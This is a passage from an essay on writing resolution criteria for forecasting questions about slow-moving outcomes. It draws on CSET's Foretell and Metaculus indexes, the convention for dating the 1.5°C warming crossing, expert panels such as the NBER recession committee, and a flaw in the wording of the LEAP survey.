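An index can also combine forecasts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this in a pilot called Foretell. *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes the design. Experts propose a scenario, a broad picture of the world three to seven years ahead, and list the trends that would signal movement towards it. Staff then find several measurable quantities, or metrics, for each trend, and a crowd forecasts them.

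*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) applies the method to three scenarios for 2025. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the US and China rise while the AI industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and the industry booms with a remote, global workforce. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry grows.

They normalise each metric by measuring how far the crowd's forecast departs from the historical trend. They project the metric forward from its history, subtract the projection from the forecast, and divide by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For instance, the crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. Four metrics of US–China tension had an average departure of 0.6. Weighting trade at 50% and Chinese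 incursions into Japanese airspace at 10% raised the average to 0.8.

Page and colleagues did not combine their indicators into one number per scenario because they thought doing so would magnify errors without adding insight. The table supports their view. A plus means that an increase in the indicator signals the scenario, and a minus means that it signals the opposite. The last row is a plain average of their figures, which they did not calculate themselves.

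| Trend | Departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | + | − | + |
| Defense Department AI research | 0.2 | + | − | + |
| Commercial AI research | 0.2 | − | + | + |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | − | + | not used |
| Remote work in technology | 5.2 | − | + | not used |
| Plain average | | −0.86 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

They judged the two scenarios with rising tensions to be the most likely, but the plain average ranks "Virtually Integrated" first, entirely because of one metric about remote software jobs in the first year of the pandemic. Capping each score would have prevented this.

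CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd's forecasts beat the projections on 16 metrics that had resolved. Some of those questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

A second trial concerned the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. CSET asked 17 stakeholders for forecasts and for their views on how each factor would affect the relationship, then compared their forecasts with more than 2,700 from nearly 400 people. Stakeholders who expected the relationship to improve made clearly different forecasts from the rest on three metrics: Americans' confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd agreed with the less optimistic group on all three. Stakeholders mostly agreed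 on what each factor signalled, but nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, while nobody in the other group did. This kind of disagreement is harder to settle than one about weights, because people disagree about whether the indicator should raise or lower the index.

CSET reports that Foretell joined a larger forecasting programme for US government policy in January 2022. Foretell's trials helped people find where they disagreed but didn't test whether the combined metrics tracked the scenarios.

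### Metaculus's indexes

Metaculus now runs three indexes of forecasting questions, which cover how fast society adopts AI, readiness for AGI and threats to US democracy. Metaculus designed the format for questions too vague to resolve, such as "How ready will we be for AGI in 2030?" Whoever creates an index picks the questions, decides whether a Yes to each should raise or lower the index, and assigns the weights. The result is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100.

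The weights for the readiness index came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before then. They argued over the proposed questions and each distributed ten points among them, which narrowed the list to eight. Two questions tied for first place in the preliminary results, one about legislation on companies' safety policies, outside audits and transparency, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

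The OECD calls this method budget allocation and considers it workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. It warns that experts may give points for urgency instead of importance. The oracle prompt creates a similar problem, because participants have little reason to ask about something they already know. They were therefore partly rating value of information, meaning how much an answer would change their beliefs. That is a good way to choose what to forecast, but an index that has to resolve whether a harm occurred needs weights for severity, and a harm can be severe even if everyone expects it.

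The U.S. Democracy Threat Index averages the probabilities of 39 events chosen by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. It has no explicit weights, but averaging weights every event equally. An official ordering federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order therefore counts as much as two prediction markets giving a twice-elected former president more than a 20% chance of a major-party nomination.

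The average is also easy to misread as the chance that democracy will fail. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post, reports that the average for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%. An average of 39% means that forecasters expect about 15 of the 39 events to happen. The 8-point fall could come from every event becoming slightly less likely or from about three likely ones becoming nearly impossible.

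An average of several events' probabilities doesn't give the chance of crossing a threshold, such as all of them happening, so anyone who wants that probability has to ask for it directly. If two events each have a 50% chance, the index is 50% whether or not they are related. But the chance that both happen is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together.

### Disputing the weights

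Opponents of indexes mainly object that the weights are arbitrary. The OECD concedes in its handbook that weights are "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and they can change the results a lot. In the handbook's comparison of 23 countries on technology, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights based on experts' comparisons of pairs of indicators.

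Choosing the weights for an index involves value judgments, but an index is usually considered valid if its construction is transparent. Publishing the weights before a forecasting question opens also lets people dispute them before anyone knows which answer the weights will favour. Metaculus says it hopes readers will disagree with its weights. A question with a single indicator also involves a value judgment, because it gives everything else a weight of zero.

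This reply is convincing for visible weights, less so for goalposts, and even less so for indicators that the author left out. When Metaculus announced prizes for the democracy index, a commenter accused Bright Line Watch of listing things the Trump administration might do and omitting questions that would reflect badly on Democrats. Metaculus answered that the group had also harshly criticised the Biden administration. A post on Astral Codex Ten raises the related concern that the index may make 2021–24 look too healthy, because Metaculus filled in those years afterwards, using questions written in 2025 by people who naturally thought of that year's threats. The post suggests that this bias will matter less over time if the questions stay the same, because nobody in 2025 could have tailored them to the disputes of 2035.

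If people can't agree on weights, the criteria can list several sets and require a Yes under every set. In the benefits example, doubling the first indicator's points gives an arithmetic index of 0.625, doubling the second's gives 0.55 and doubling the third's gives 0.425. The question would resolve No if all three indexes had to reach 0.5, but Yes if two were enough.

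## Dating a slow crossing: what the 1.5°C convention teaches

An indicator or an index can pass its threshold one year and fall back below it the next, so the criteria also have to specify when a crossing counts. Climate scientists have worked on this problem for years. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. But the agreement did not define how to measure current warming or how to tell when it has reached 1.5°C, as *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) points out.

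Monthly warming has now passed both the 1.5°C and 2°C limits. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) reports that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but explains that the Paris goals refer to warming over decades. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) puts warming by that standard at about 1.4°C to 1.5°C.

### The baseline and the 20-year average

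"Pre-industrial" usually means the average for 1850–1900, a convention of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Forster and colleagues note that the world had probably warmed a little before 1850. The choice of baseline has a large effect. November 28, 2026 was 2.3°C warmer than the same date in the late nineteenth century, but only 1.4°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average for that date.

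The IPCC says the world has reached a level of warming when the 20-year average exceeds it, and dates the crossing to the middle of that period. The average for 2001–2020 reached 1.0°C, so the world crossed 1.0°C in 2011. The first month above 1.0°C had come 21 years earlier, in March 1990.

Under the same rule, 2024 did not count as the crossing of 1.5°C, although it was the first calendar year above that level. A 20-year average centred on the end of 2024 covers 2015–2034, so nobody can calculate it yet. Forster and colleagues put 2024 at 1.51°C, but estimate that human-induced warming was 0.15°C lower. Much of the difference came from natural variation such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. The next year was cooler, at 1.39°C.

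The year 2026 will probably be another that exceeds 1.5°C without settling whether long-term warming has reached that level. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47°C for January to September, before most of the current El Niño's effect. Copernicus, the EU's climate monitoring service, has since called it virtually certain that the full year will exceed 1.5°C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate the remaining 0.13°C takes about five years, and they expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030.

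### What the average costs

On a steady trend, the average of the last *n* yearly values equals the value in the middle of the period, which is (*n* − 1)/2 years old. A 20-year average therefore lags the current level by 9.5 years, or about 0.26°C if warming is 0.27°C per decade. When the current level reaches 1.5°C, the 20-year average will be only 1.24°C, and it won't reach 1.5°C until the current level is 1.76°C.

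Dating the crossing to the midpoint corrects the date, but people still learn it ten years late. The world passed 0.5°C in 1985 by this method, and nobody could have confirmed it until 1995. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, governments noted warming of "about 1.1 °C", which was the average for 2011–2020 and, as Betts and colleagues observed, already out of date. (Economists put up with a similar delay in dating recessions, which in the United States is the job of a committee.)

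A shorter window reduces the delay but leaves more noise. If yearly fluctuations are independent, a 10-year average gives an answer five years sooner than a 20-year average but is about 41% noisier. In practice, warm years tend to cluster because one El Niño can affect two calendar years, so a short window is worse than this suggests.

### Ten years of data and ten of projection

*Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) proposes a 20-year average that combines observations from the past ten years with a forecast or climate projection for the next ten. Because this average is centred on the present, it shows a crossing at once, without a ten-year wait for more observations.

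Betts and colleagues wanted an indicator that was prompt and consistent with the IPCC's definition. Several existing methods are prompt, such as taking the end of a 30-year trend line or estimating human-induced warming directly. But these are not 20-year averages, so switching to one could make the crossing seem earlier or later than the IPCC had projected merely because the definition had changed. Betts and colleagues also rejected human-induced warming because people experience the actual temperature, whatever caused it. The table gives some of their results.

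| Method | Level for 2022 | Passed 1.0°C | Passed 1.2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last 20 years | 1.03°C | 2011 (known in 2021) | not yet known |
| Average of last 10 years | 1.15°C | 2012 (known in 2017) | not yet known |
| End of 30-year trend in observations | 1.23°C | 2013 | 2022 |
| Human-induced warming | 1.26°C | 2012 | 2020 |
| 10 years observed + WMO forecast | 1.31°C | 2011 | 2018 |
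| 10 years observed + UK projection | 1.25°C | 2014 | 2020 |

The proposal suits governments better than it suits forecasting questions. Half of the number is a forecast, so resolving a question with it would partly score forecasters against another forecast. The choice of forecast also affects the answer. A 1.3°C threshold would have counted as crossed by 2022 under the WMO forecast but not under the UK projection. A platform could still publish such a figure as a provisional result and score the question once the observed data are available.

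### What a first hot year signals

Two papers published in 2025 examine what an early crossing implies about the long-term one. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…*, found that the first year above 1.5°C falls inside the first 20-year period averaging 1.5°C, unless countries cut emissions very sharply. When the warming trend is strong, a single year is very unlikely to be hotter than the average of the decades that follow. Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach*, studied the twelve consecutive months at or above 1.5°C ending in June 2024. In climate models, the long-term crossing usually comes well before such a run.

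Neither result gives a date. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that both research teams emphasised that they had not shown that the limit had already been breached. A 20-year period that includes 2024 could start as early as 2005 or as late as 2024, so its midpoint could fall anywhere from about 2015 to 2034.

Several hot years are a stronger signal than one. According to *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, a single year above 1.5°C can come up to 12 years before the crossing, but after three such years it is very likely that human-induced warming has reached 1.5°C. That rule may soon be tested, because the first two years would be 2024 and 2026, and Hausfather expects 2027 to be the hottest year on record. The third hot year would then come about three years before Forster and colleagues expect the crossing. Much of the heat in 2026 and 2027 would come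 from the same El Niño, so those two years would not be independent evidence.

Whether a year above 1.5°C signals a long-term crossing also depends on later emissions. *Early Warning of Crossing the 1.5°C Global Temperature Change Threshold* (Rosen, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) found that with steep emission cuts, one or several years could exceed 1.5°C without the long-term level ever doing so. An early crossing is therefore a good reason to raise a forecast probability, but not to resolve the question.

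### Which dataset, and which release?

Several groups calculate global temperature, and their results differ slightly. Forster and colleagues average four datasets to get 1.51°C for 2024, while Copernicus's own dataset, ERA5, gives about 1.6°C. Hausfather warns that recent differences have been as large as 0.1°C, so other groups may find that November 2026 stayed below 2°C. At the current rate, the world takes nearly four years to warm by 0.1°C.

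WMO deals with this by combining datasets. In January, WMO (2026) estimated 1.44°C ± 0.13°C for 2025, based on eight datasets. Two ranked 2025 as the second-warmest year and six as the third-warmest. A question about the year's rank could have resolved either way if its criteria didn't name a source.

The figures also change after publication. WMO's *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* (2025) reported 1.42°C for the first eight months of that year. The figure published in January 2026 for the full year was 1.44°C, but in March WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gave about 1.43°C. A question on whether 2025 would reach 1.44°C could have resolved Yes in January and No in March.

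Changes in method can matter more. Forster and colleagues now put human-induced warming in 2017 about 0.1°C higher than an IPCC report did in 2018, because both the methods and the data have changed. The difference equals nearly four years of warming.

### The same choices for an AI series

A question about any slow outcome needs the same five choices: a baseline, a smoothing window, a rule for dating the crossing, a way to handle competing datasets, and a rule for when a figure is final. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worry is software shutting people out of work. A labour ministry surveys employers every year about the share of job applications they reject without anyone reading them. The average for 2015–2019 was 20%, and the question writer sets the threshold 20 points higher, at 40%.

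| Year | Rejected unread | Five-year mean centred on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 31% | |
| 2028 | 34% | |
| 2029 | 41% | 36.0% |
| 2030 | 36% | 37.6% |
| 2031 | 38% | 39.4% |
| 2032 | 39% | 39.0% |
| 2033 | 43% | 40.6% |
| 2034 | 39% | 42.0% |
| 2035 | 44% | 43.6% |
| 2036 | 45% | |
| 2037 | 47% | |

In 2029 a recession buried employers in applications, and they stopped reading many of them. Three dating rules give three different years.

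| Rule | Year of crossing | Last survey needed |
|---|---|---|
| First touch: any year at 40% or more | 2029 | 2029 |
| Sustained: three such years in a row, dated to the first | 2035 | 2037 |
| Centred mean: five-year mean at 40% or more | 2033 | 2035 |

The first-touch rule resolves soonest and is the easiest to check, but here it dates the crossing to the recession. The sustained rule is unaffected by the recession but too sensitive to the dip to 39% in 2034, which restarted the count. If the survey had found 40% that year, the crossing would have moved from 2035 to 2033. The centred mean is less sensitive to any one year, so it is the best of the three for this series if forecasters can wait.

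If the question asks whether the crossing will happen by the end of 2034, the answer is Yes under both the first-touch rule and the centred mean, but No under the sustained rule. With the centred mean, nobody can confirm the Yes until the 2035 survey comes out in 2036. The criteria therefore need two dates, one for the last year in which a crossing counts and a later one for resolving the question.

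The other four choices also move the crossing, even if the question writer keeps the centred mean.

- **Baseline.** If the average for 2020–2024 was 23% and the writer uses that instead, the threshold becomes 43% and the crossing moves from 2033 to 2035.
- **Window.** A three-year mean reaches 40% in 2032, and the resolver knows it after one more survey instead of two.
- **Datasets.** Suppose a recruiters' association runs its own survey and always gets a result 2 points lower. Averaging the two surveys moves the crossing to 2034.
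- **Revisions.** If the ministry first reports 40% for 2035 and later corrects it to 44%, the first release gives a mean of 39.8% for 2033. The crossing then appears to happen in 2034.

The method that Betts and colleagues proposed also works here, but it can give a false alarm when few surveys are available. Once the 2033 survey is out, a resolver can fit a straight line to the figures since 2027 and extend it by two years, to about 44% and 45%. The provisional mean for 2033 is then 41.7%, so the resolver correctly identifies a crossing two years before the final data. After the 2029 survey, however, the resolver would have had only three points to fit. The line would have reached 45% and 50% over the next two years, giving a provisional mean for 2029 of 40.3%, when the final mean was 36%.

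A question with all five choices fixed could read as follows.

> Will the five-year centred mean of the share of job applications rejected unread reach 40% for any year from 2029 to 2034? The ministry's survey is the only source. The threshold stays at 40% even if the ministry later revises its figures for 2015–2019. The resolver uses the yearly figures that the ministry's website shows on 31 December 2037, including any revisions up to then. The platform may publish provisional estimates before that date but does not score them.

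### Where the comparison with temperature fails

Climate scientists disagree by a tenth of a degree, but they agree that they are measuring temperature. Two surveys of unread job applications may differ because only one counts an application as read if a recruiter opened it for two seconds. Averaging the surveys would not bring the resolver closer to the truth because they measure different things, so the question writer has to choose a definition first.

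Human-induced warming has also risen fairly steadily, so its average over a period is close to its value at the midpoint. AI use could grow much faster. If a quantity doubles every year, its centred five-year mean is 1.55 times the value in the middle year, so the mean crosses the threshold more than seven months too early. A mean of the past five years crosses too late. When the quantity itself reaches the threshold, that mean is only 39% of the threshold, and by the time the mean reaches it, the quantity is about 2.6 times the threshold. For growth like this, the writer could average the logarithms, which rise in a straight line.

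A centred mean can also miss a harm that later reverses. Suppose in the invented example a new law required employers to read every application from 2035, and the share fell to 10% that year. The mean for 2033 would then be 33.8%, and the mean would never reach 40%, although for years employers had been turning away about two in five applicants without reading their applications. If a harm is serious even when it is temporary, a sustained rule with a short period, such as two years or several consecutive quarters, is safer.

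A 20-year window like the IPCC's is too long for most AI series. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the first 20 full calendar years after its release will end in 2042. A window of three to five years is more practical, but it may not outlast an ordinary recession, and employment data contain plenty of other noise.

Projections are also much less reliable for AI. When Betts and colleagues tried three future emissions scenarios with the UK projections, the estimates of warming for 2022 differed by only 0.02°C. Forecasts of how employers will use AI in ten years aren't based on comparable physics, and a new law or a cheaper model could make them wrong within months. Question writers can borrow the centred mean from climate science, but for most AI harms they should wait for the data before resolving a question.

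## Asking a panel to judge whether the harm has occurred

Waiting for the data only works if somebody is collecting the right data. Nobody publishes a series on whether an employee looked at each case first, which is Part B of the question about British bank accounts. A panel of a few suitable people could instead read whatever evidence exists and vote on the answer.

Some ideas need a panel even when there is plenty of data. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) writes that an index makes vague ideas easier to handle, but concedes that "disempowering humanity" remains very ambiguous even with one.

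Around 2019 a small company called Parallel launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who would resolve questions for any forecasting project that asked. When nobody has built the system a question asks about, a council could judge what would have happened if somebody had tried. Suppose somebody in 2000 had asked whether AI would reach a superhuman level at Othello by 2020 purely by playing against itself. The technology of 2020 could very plausibly have done it, but the strict answer is No if nobody built the system. HS30b has the same problem with its 1980s video game.

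Parallel wanted its council to have at least five members from different organisations. They would meet about once a quarter and decide by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Projects applied through a form, Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, and heard within a week whether the council could take their question. The council seems to have lapsed. The companion dictionary of AI terms, Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019), was still at version 0.3.0 in 2025.

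The idea remained in use after the council ended. A long list of AI questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned leaves many answers to an unnamed "resolution council", including the share of US patents for designs that AI mostly generated. Another question on the list is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run ten or more times the size of GPT-4's. A note expresses doubt that a council should resolve that question, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A panel is useful only if time or access to evidence will give it information that forecasters don't have yet.

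### Recessions, famines and the Anthropocene

Some expert committees have been settling similar questions for decades. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, has dated recessions since 1978. It looks for a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, but a fall that meets one of these criteria strongly can count as a recession even if it meets another weakly. In 2020 the fall lasted only two months, from February to April, but it was so deep and broad that the committee called it a recession.

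The committee is slow because it waits until it is sure. It took a year to announce the recession that began in December 2007. It announced the start of the 2020 recession in June of that year, but didn't announce the end until July 2021, fifteen months after the recession was over.

The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for stimulus payments, uses a formula instead of a committee to identify the start of a recession. It signals one when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. The rule signaled a recession on 8 May 2020, a month before the committee announced one. It did so again in August 2024, at 0.53 points, but output kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm had already warned that immigration was enlarging the workforce and could raise unemployment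 without a recession. A question on whether a recession would begin in 2024 would have resolved Yes that August under the rule. If the question had relied on the committee, the answer would have been No, but forecasters would have had to wait a year or more to be confident of it.

Famine classification uses both numerical thresholds and a panel of experts. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, governments and aid organisations run together, sets three thresholds for a famine: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least 2 people in every 10,000 each day. Deaths are hard to count in a war, so the IPC also allows a finding on "reasonable evidence" when the data clearly pass two of the thresholds and analysts can infer the third. A Famine Review Committee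 of independent experts checks the analysis.

In June 2024 the committee declined to endorse an outside analysis that pointed to famine in northern Gaza. On 22 August 2025 it confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate. Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standard, because the committee had used children's arm measurements, which have a 15% threshold, instead of weight for height, which has a 30% threshold. The IPC answered that its rules already allowed this. The thresholds narrowed the dispute to a point that outsiders could check in the IPC's manual.

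In 2019 a geological working group voted 29 to 4 to treat the Anthropocene, the period of overwhelming human influence on the planet, as a formal unit of geological time. It later proposed a new epoch starting in 1952, using plutonium found in a Canadian lake and left by bomb tests as the marker. In March 2024 the subcommission above it rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4; approval required 60% in favour. The subcommission's chair and one of its vice-chairs disputed the vote's validity, partly over which members were eligible, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

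Hardly any of the twelve doubted that people had transformed the planet. Some thought that a 1952 start date left out farming and the Industrial Revolution, and some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, which needs no fixed starting date. A forecaster who treated the vote as a test of whether people had transformed the planet would have been badly wrong about the result. Support also depended heavily on who voted, at 88% in one group and 25% in the other.

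### Building a panel for the bank question

A question writer who wants a panel for Part B has seven choices to make, ideally before anyone forecasts.

The panel for Part B needs people who understand how banks screen customers, such as a former head of a financial-crime team, a statistician, and somebody who has handled complaints from people who lost their accounts. Current employees of the banks should not serve on it. Nine members is a reasonable number, since a smaller panel depends heavily on one or two people and a larger one is hard to keep together for six years. If people disagree about what the harm is, the panel should include the main camps, because otherwise whoever chooses the members also decides the answer.

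Somebody then has to appoint the panelists. Metaculus normally forbids questions that let the author or other users decide the answer. It makes an exception for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the platform. A Metaculus Resolution Council can settle these, and the resolution criteria name its members. Leaving the appointment until later is risky. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. By then, anyone choosing an arbiter could have guessed which side each candidate would favour. For Part B, a professional body such as the Royal Statistical Society could appoint the panel before the question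 opens.

The panel needs a question of fact. If asked "Has automation gone too far in British banking?", the nine judges would each give an opinion about what is too far. "Did banks end most of these relationships without an employee examining the case?" has a factual answer, although the judges have to estimate it. They also need a stated standard of proof, or each will privately pick one. A judge who is 60% sure should vote Yes if the standard is "more likely than not" and No if it is 95% confidence. Whether AI caused the harm is best decided in a separate vote, because a judge who agrees that the harm occurred but doubts that AI caused it can't express both views in one Yes or No.

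The judges should all see the same evidence. Parallel planned to prepare a briefing for its council, which saves time but gives the briefing's writer a lot of influence. It is safer to let anyone submit material by a deadline and to publish the whole file afterwards. For Part B, the file could hold the regulator's statistics, the banks' descriptions of their procedures and the published decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman's cases come only from customers who complained, so they aren't a random sample of closures. The people under judgment may also stop cooperating, as Sudan's government did when it suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024.

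Requiring more than a simple majority of judges to agree that the harm has occurred reduces false alarms. If the harm has not occurred and nine judges each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a simple majority will wrongly find that it has about 2% of the time. Requiring six votes instead of five lowers this to about 0.3%.

| | At least 5 of 9 vote Yes | At least 6 of 9 vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
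| The harm occurred | 98% | 91% |
| The harm did not occur | 2% | 0.3% |

These figures are too optimistic, because real judges read the same newspapers and may use the same AI systems to summarise the file. If all nine always make the same mistakes, they are wrong 20% of the time under either rule. A secret vote before any discussion helps keep their errors independent, but it can't correct for a file that misleads everyone.

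Choosing when to vote involves the same compromise between speed and certainty that the recession committee makes, except that a forecasting question needs a deadline. For a harm that builds up over decades, a vote every year works better than one at the end. Judges in 2045 may have forgotten what people considered normal in 2026, so they should get a few invented cases written in 2026, along with the first panel's classifications. Having each new panel classify the same cases would show whether the standard had changed. Including real past cases whose facts have since come out would also give a rough error rate.

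Finally, a panel can dissolve before the question resolves. Sempere remarks that forecasting projects tend to end when the person behind them moves on. Metaculus may choose a replacement if a member of one of its councils is unavailable. A question that runs for years needs named reserve members, a minimum number of votes and money set aside to pay the panel.

The panel can also have a smaller job. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a market based on a question from the LEAP survey, uses a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study that a panel of experts selects. The experts then choose only a source, which is easier than estimating the number themselves. Part B could use a panel in the opposite way, as a fallback for a missing source:

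> **Part B (revised).** If Part A resolves Yes, did banks end most of those relationships, in the first year that met the threshold, without an employee first examining the customer's case? If the FCA or a committee of the UK Parliament publishes an estimate by 30 June 2032, that estimate settles the question. Otherwise, the nine judges listed below vote by secret ballot in October 2032, based on the evidence file that closed on 31 August. Each judge votes for the answer they think more likely, or "cannot tell". Six votes for Yes or six for No decide the question. Reserves replace absent judges in the order listed. If neither answer gets six votes, or fewer than seven judges vote, the platform cancels Part B without scoring it.

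### Forecasting what a panel will say

When a panel resolves a question, forecasters are predicting the panel's judgment, which can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks a harm has a 5% chance of occurring, and the panel says Yes in 90% of the cases where it occurs and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. In 1,000 such situations, the forecaster should expect the panel to say Yes about 140 times, and the harm to have occurred in only 45 of those.

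| | Panel says Yes | Panel says No |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm does not occur | 9.5 | 85.5 |

If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the harm has occurred, and the panel judges correctly 90% of the time, the chance that the panel says Yes is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, nearly three times the forecaster's 5%. Reporting 14% gives an expected Brier score of 0.120, while reporting 5% gives 0.129. Lower scores are better, so the scoring rule rewards reporting the higher number. When the panel says Yes, the harm has occurred only 32% of the time.

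When a harm is rare, false alarms affect the forecast far more than missed cases. Eliminating missed cases would raise the forecast only from 14% to 14.5%, while halving false alarms would lower it from 14% to about 9%. This is a good reason to require six of nine votes and to test the panel on past cases so that forecasters can roughly estimate its error rate.

A version of this problem led to an error in the largest current survey of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported the first results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP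 panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out the mismatch and compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the argument with the institute, which had corrected the wording by early December. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

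titotal separates three questions that the original report had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might think that the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if that were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. That expert should answer the middle question with 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

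The expected vote share also depends on how far the panelists will agree with each other. If *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, *b* the share who would choose it otherwise, and *p* the chance of rapid progress, the expected share is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so a forecaster who answers 23% could hold many different beliefs about *p*, *a* and *b*.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if not | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
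|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 15% | 32% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Since they would nearly all agree, Bouchard thought someone who gave an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. That is right if the score depends on the absolute error, which rewards answering with the median. But according to titotal, LEAP uses the squared error, which rewards answering with the mean, so the best answer is 51%. The institute's original reading of the numbers would therefore have been correct for a panel that was always accurate and unanimous. Volcanologists come close to that on eruptions, but people judging whether progress has been "rapid" probably won't.

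None of this helps if respondents misunderstood the question. The scenarios filled three and a half pages with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster who responded later admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering.

The institute had a defensible reason for asking about the panel. People in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored anyway. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the wording separates a stubborn expert's own view from what the expert expects colleagues to say. titotal replied that a single number can't do this, since an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random. titotal proposes asking for the expert's own probability and, separately,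 for predictions about the panel. Only the predictions would be scored. This is clearly better, and it makes the survey only slightly longer. Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

Bouchard also disliked having to choose among three scenarios with no "none of these" option. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario, which included household robots that load dishwashers, assumed too much progress. A coauthor replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI progress since then has weakened Bouchard's worry about the slow scenario, but a panel that must choose the best of three poor matches will still produce a verdict that looks firmer than it is. LEAP has a method that could help. A member of the team explains in *Introducing LEAP* that for some topics, such as AI's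 cognitive limitations, panelists first answered in their own words, and the most common answers became the options in a later survey.

A later LEAP question asks about a majority instead of a share, so its answer is a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey of April and May 2026 asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If a majority does agree, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

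The heading of the results summary says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but leaves out both the panel and the condition attached to the 2050 date. For an expert whose answers match the medians, the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 is only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A footnote also defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Few of today's panelists will be available to vote in the 2090s, so the experts are also predicting the votes of people who have not yet been appointed, in a survey that may have ended long before then.

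### Scoring forecasters against each other

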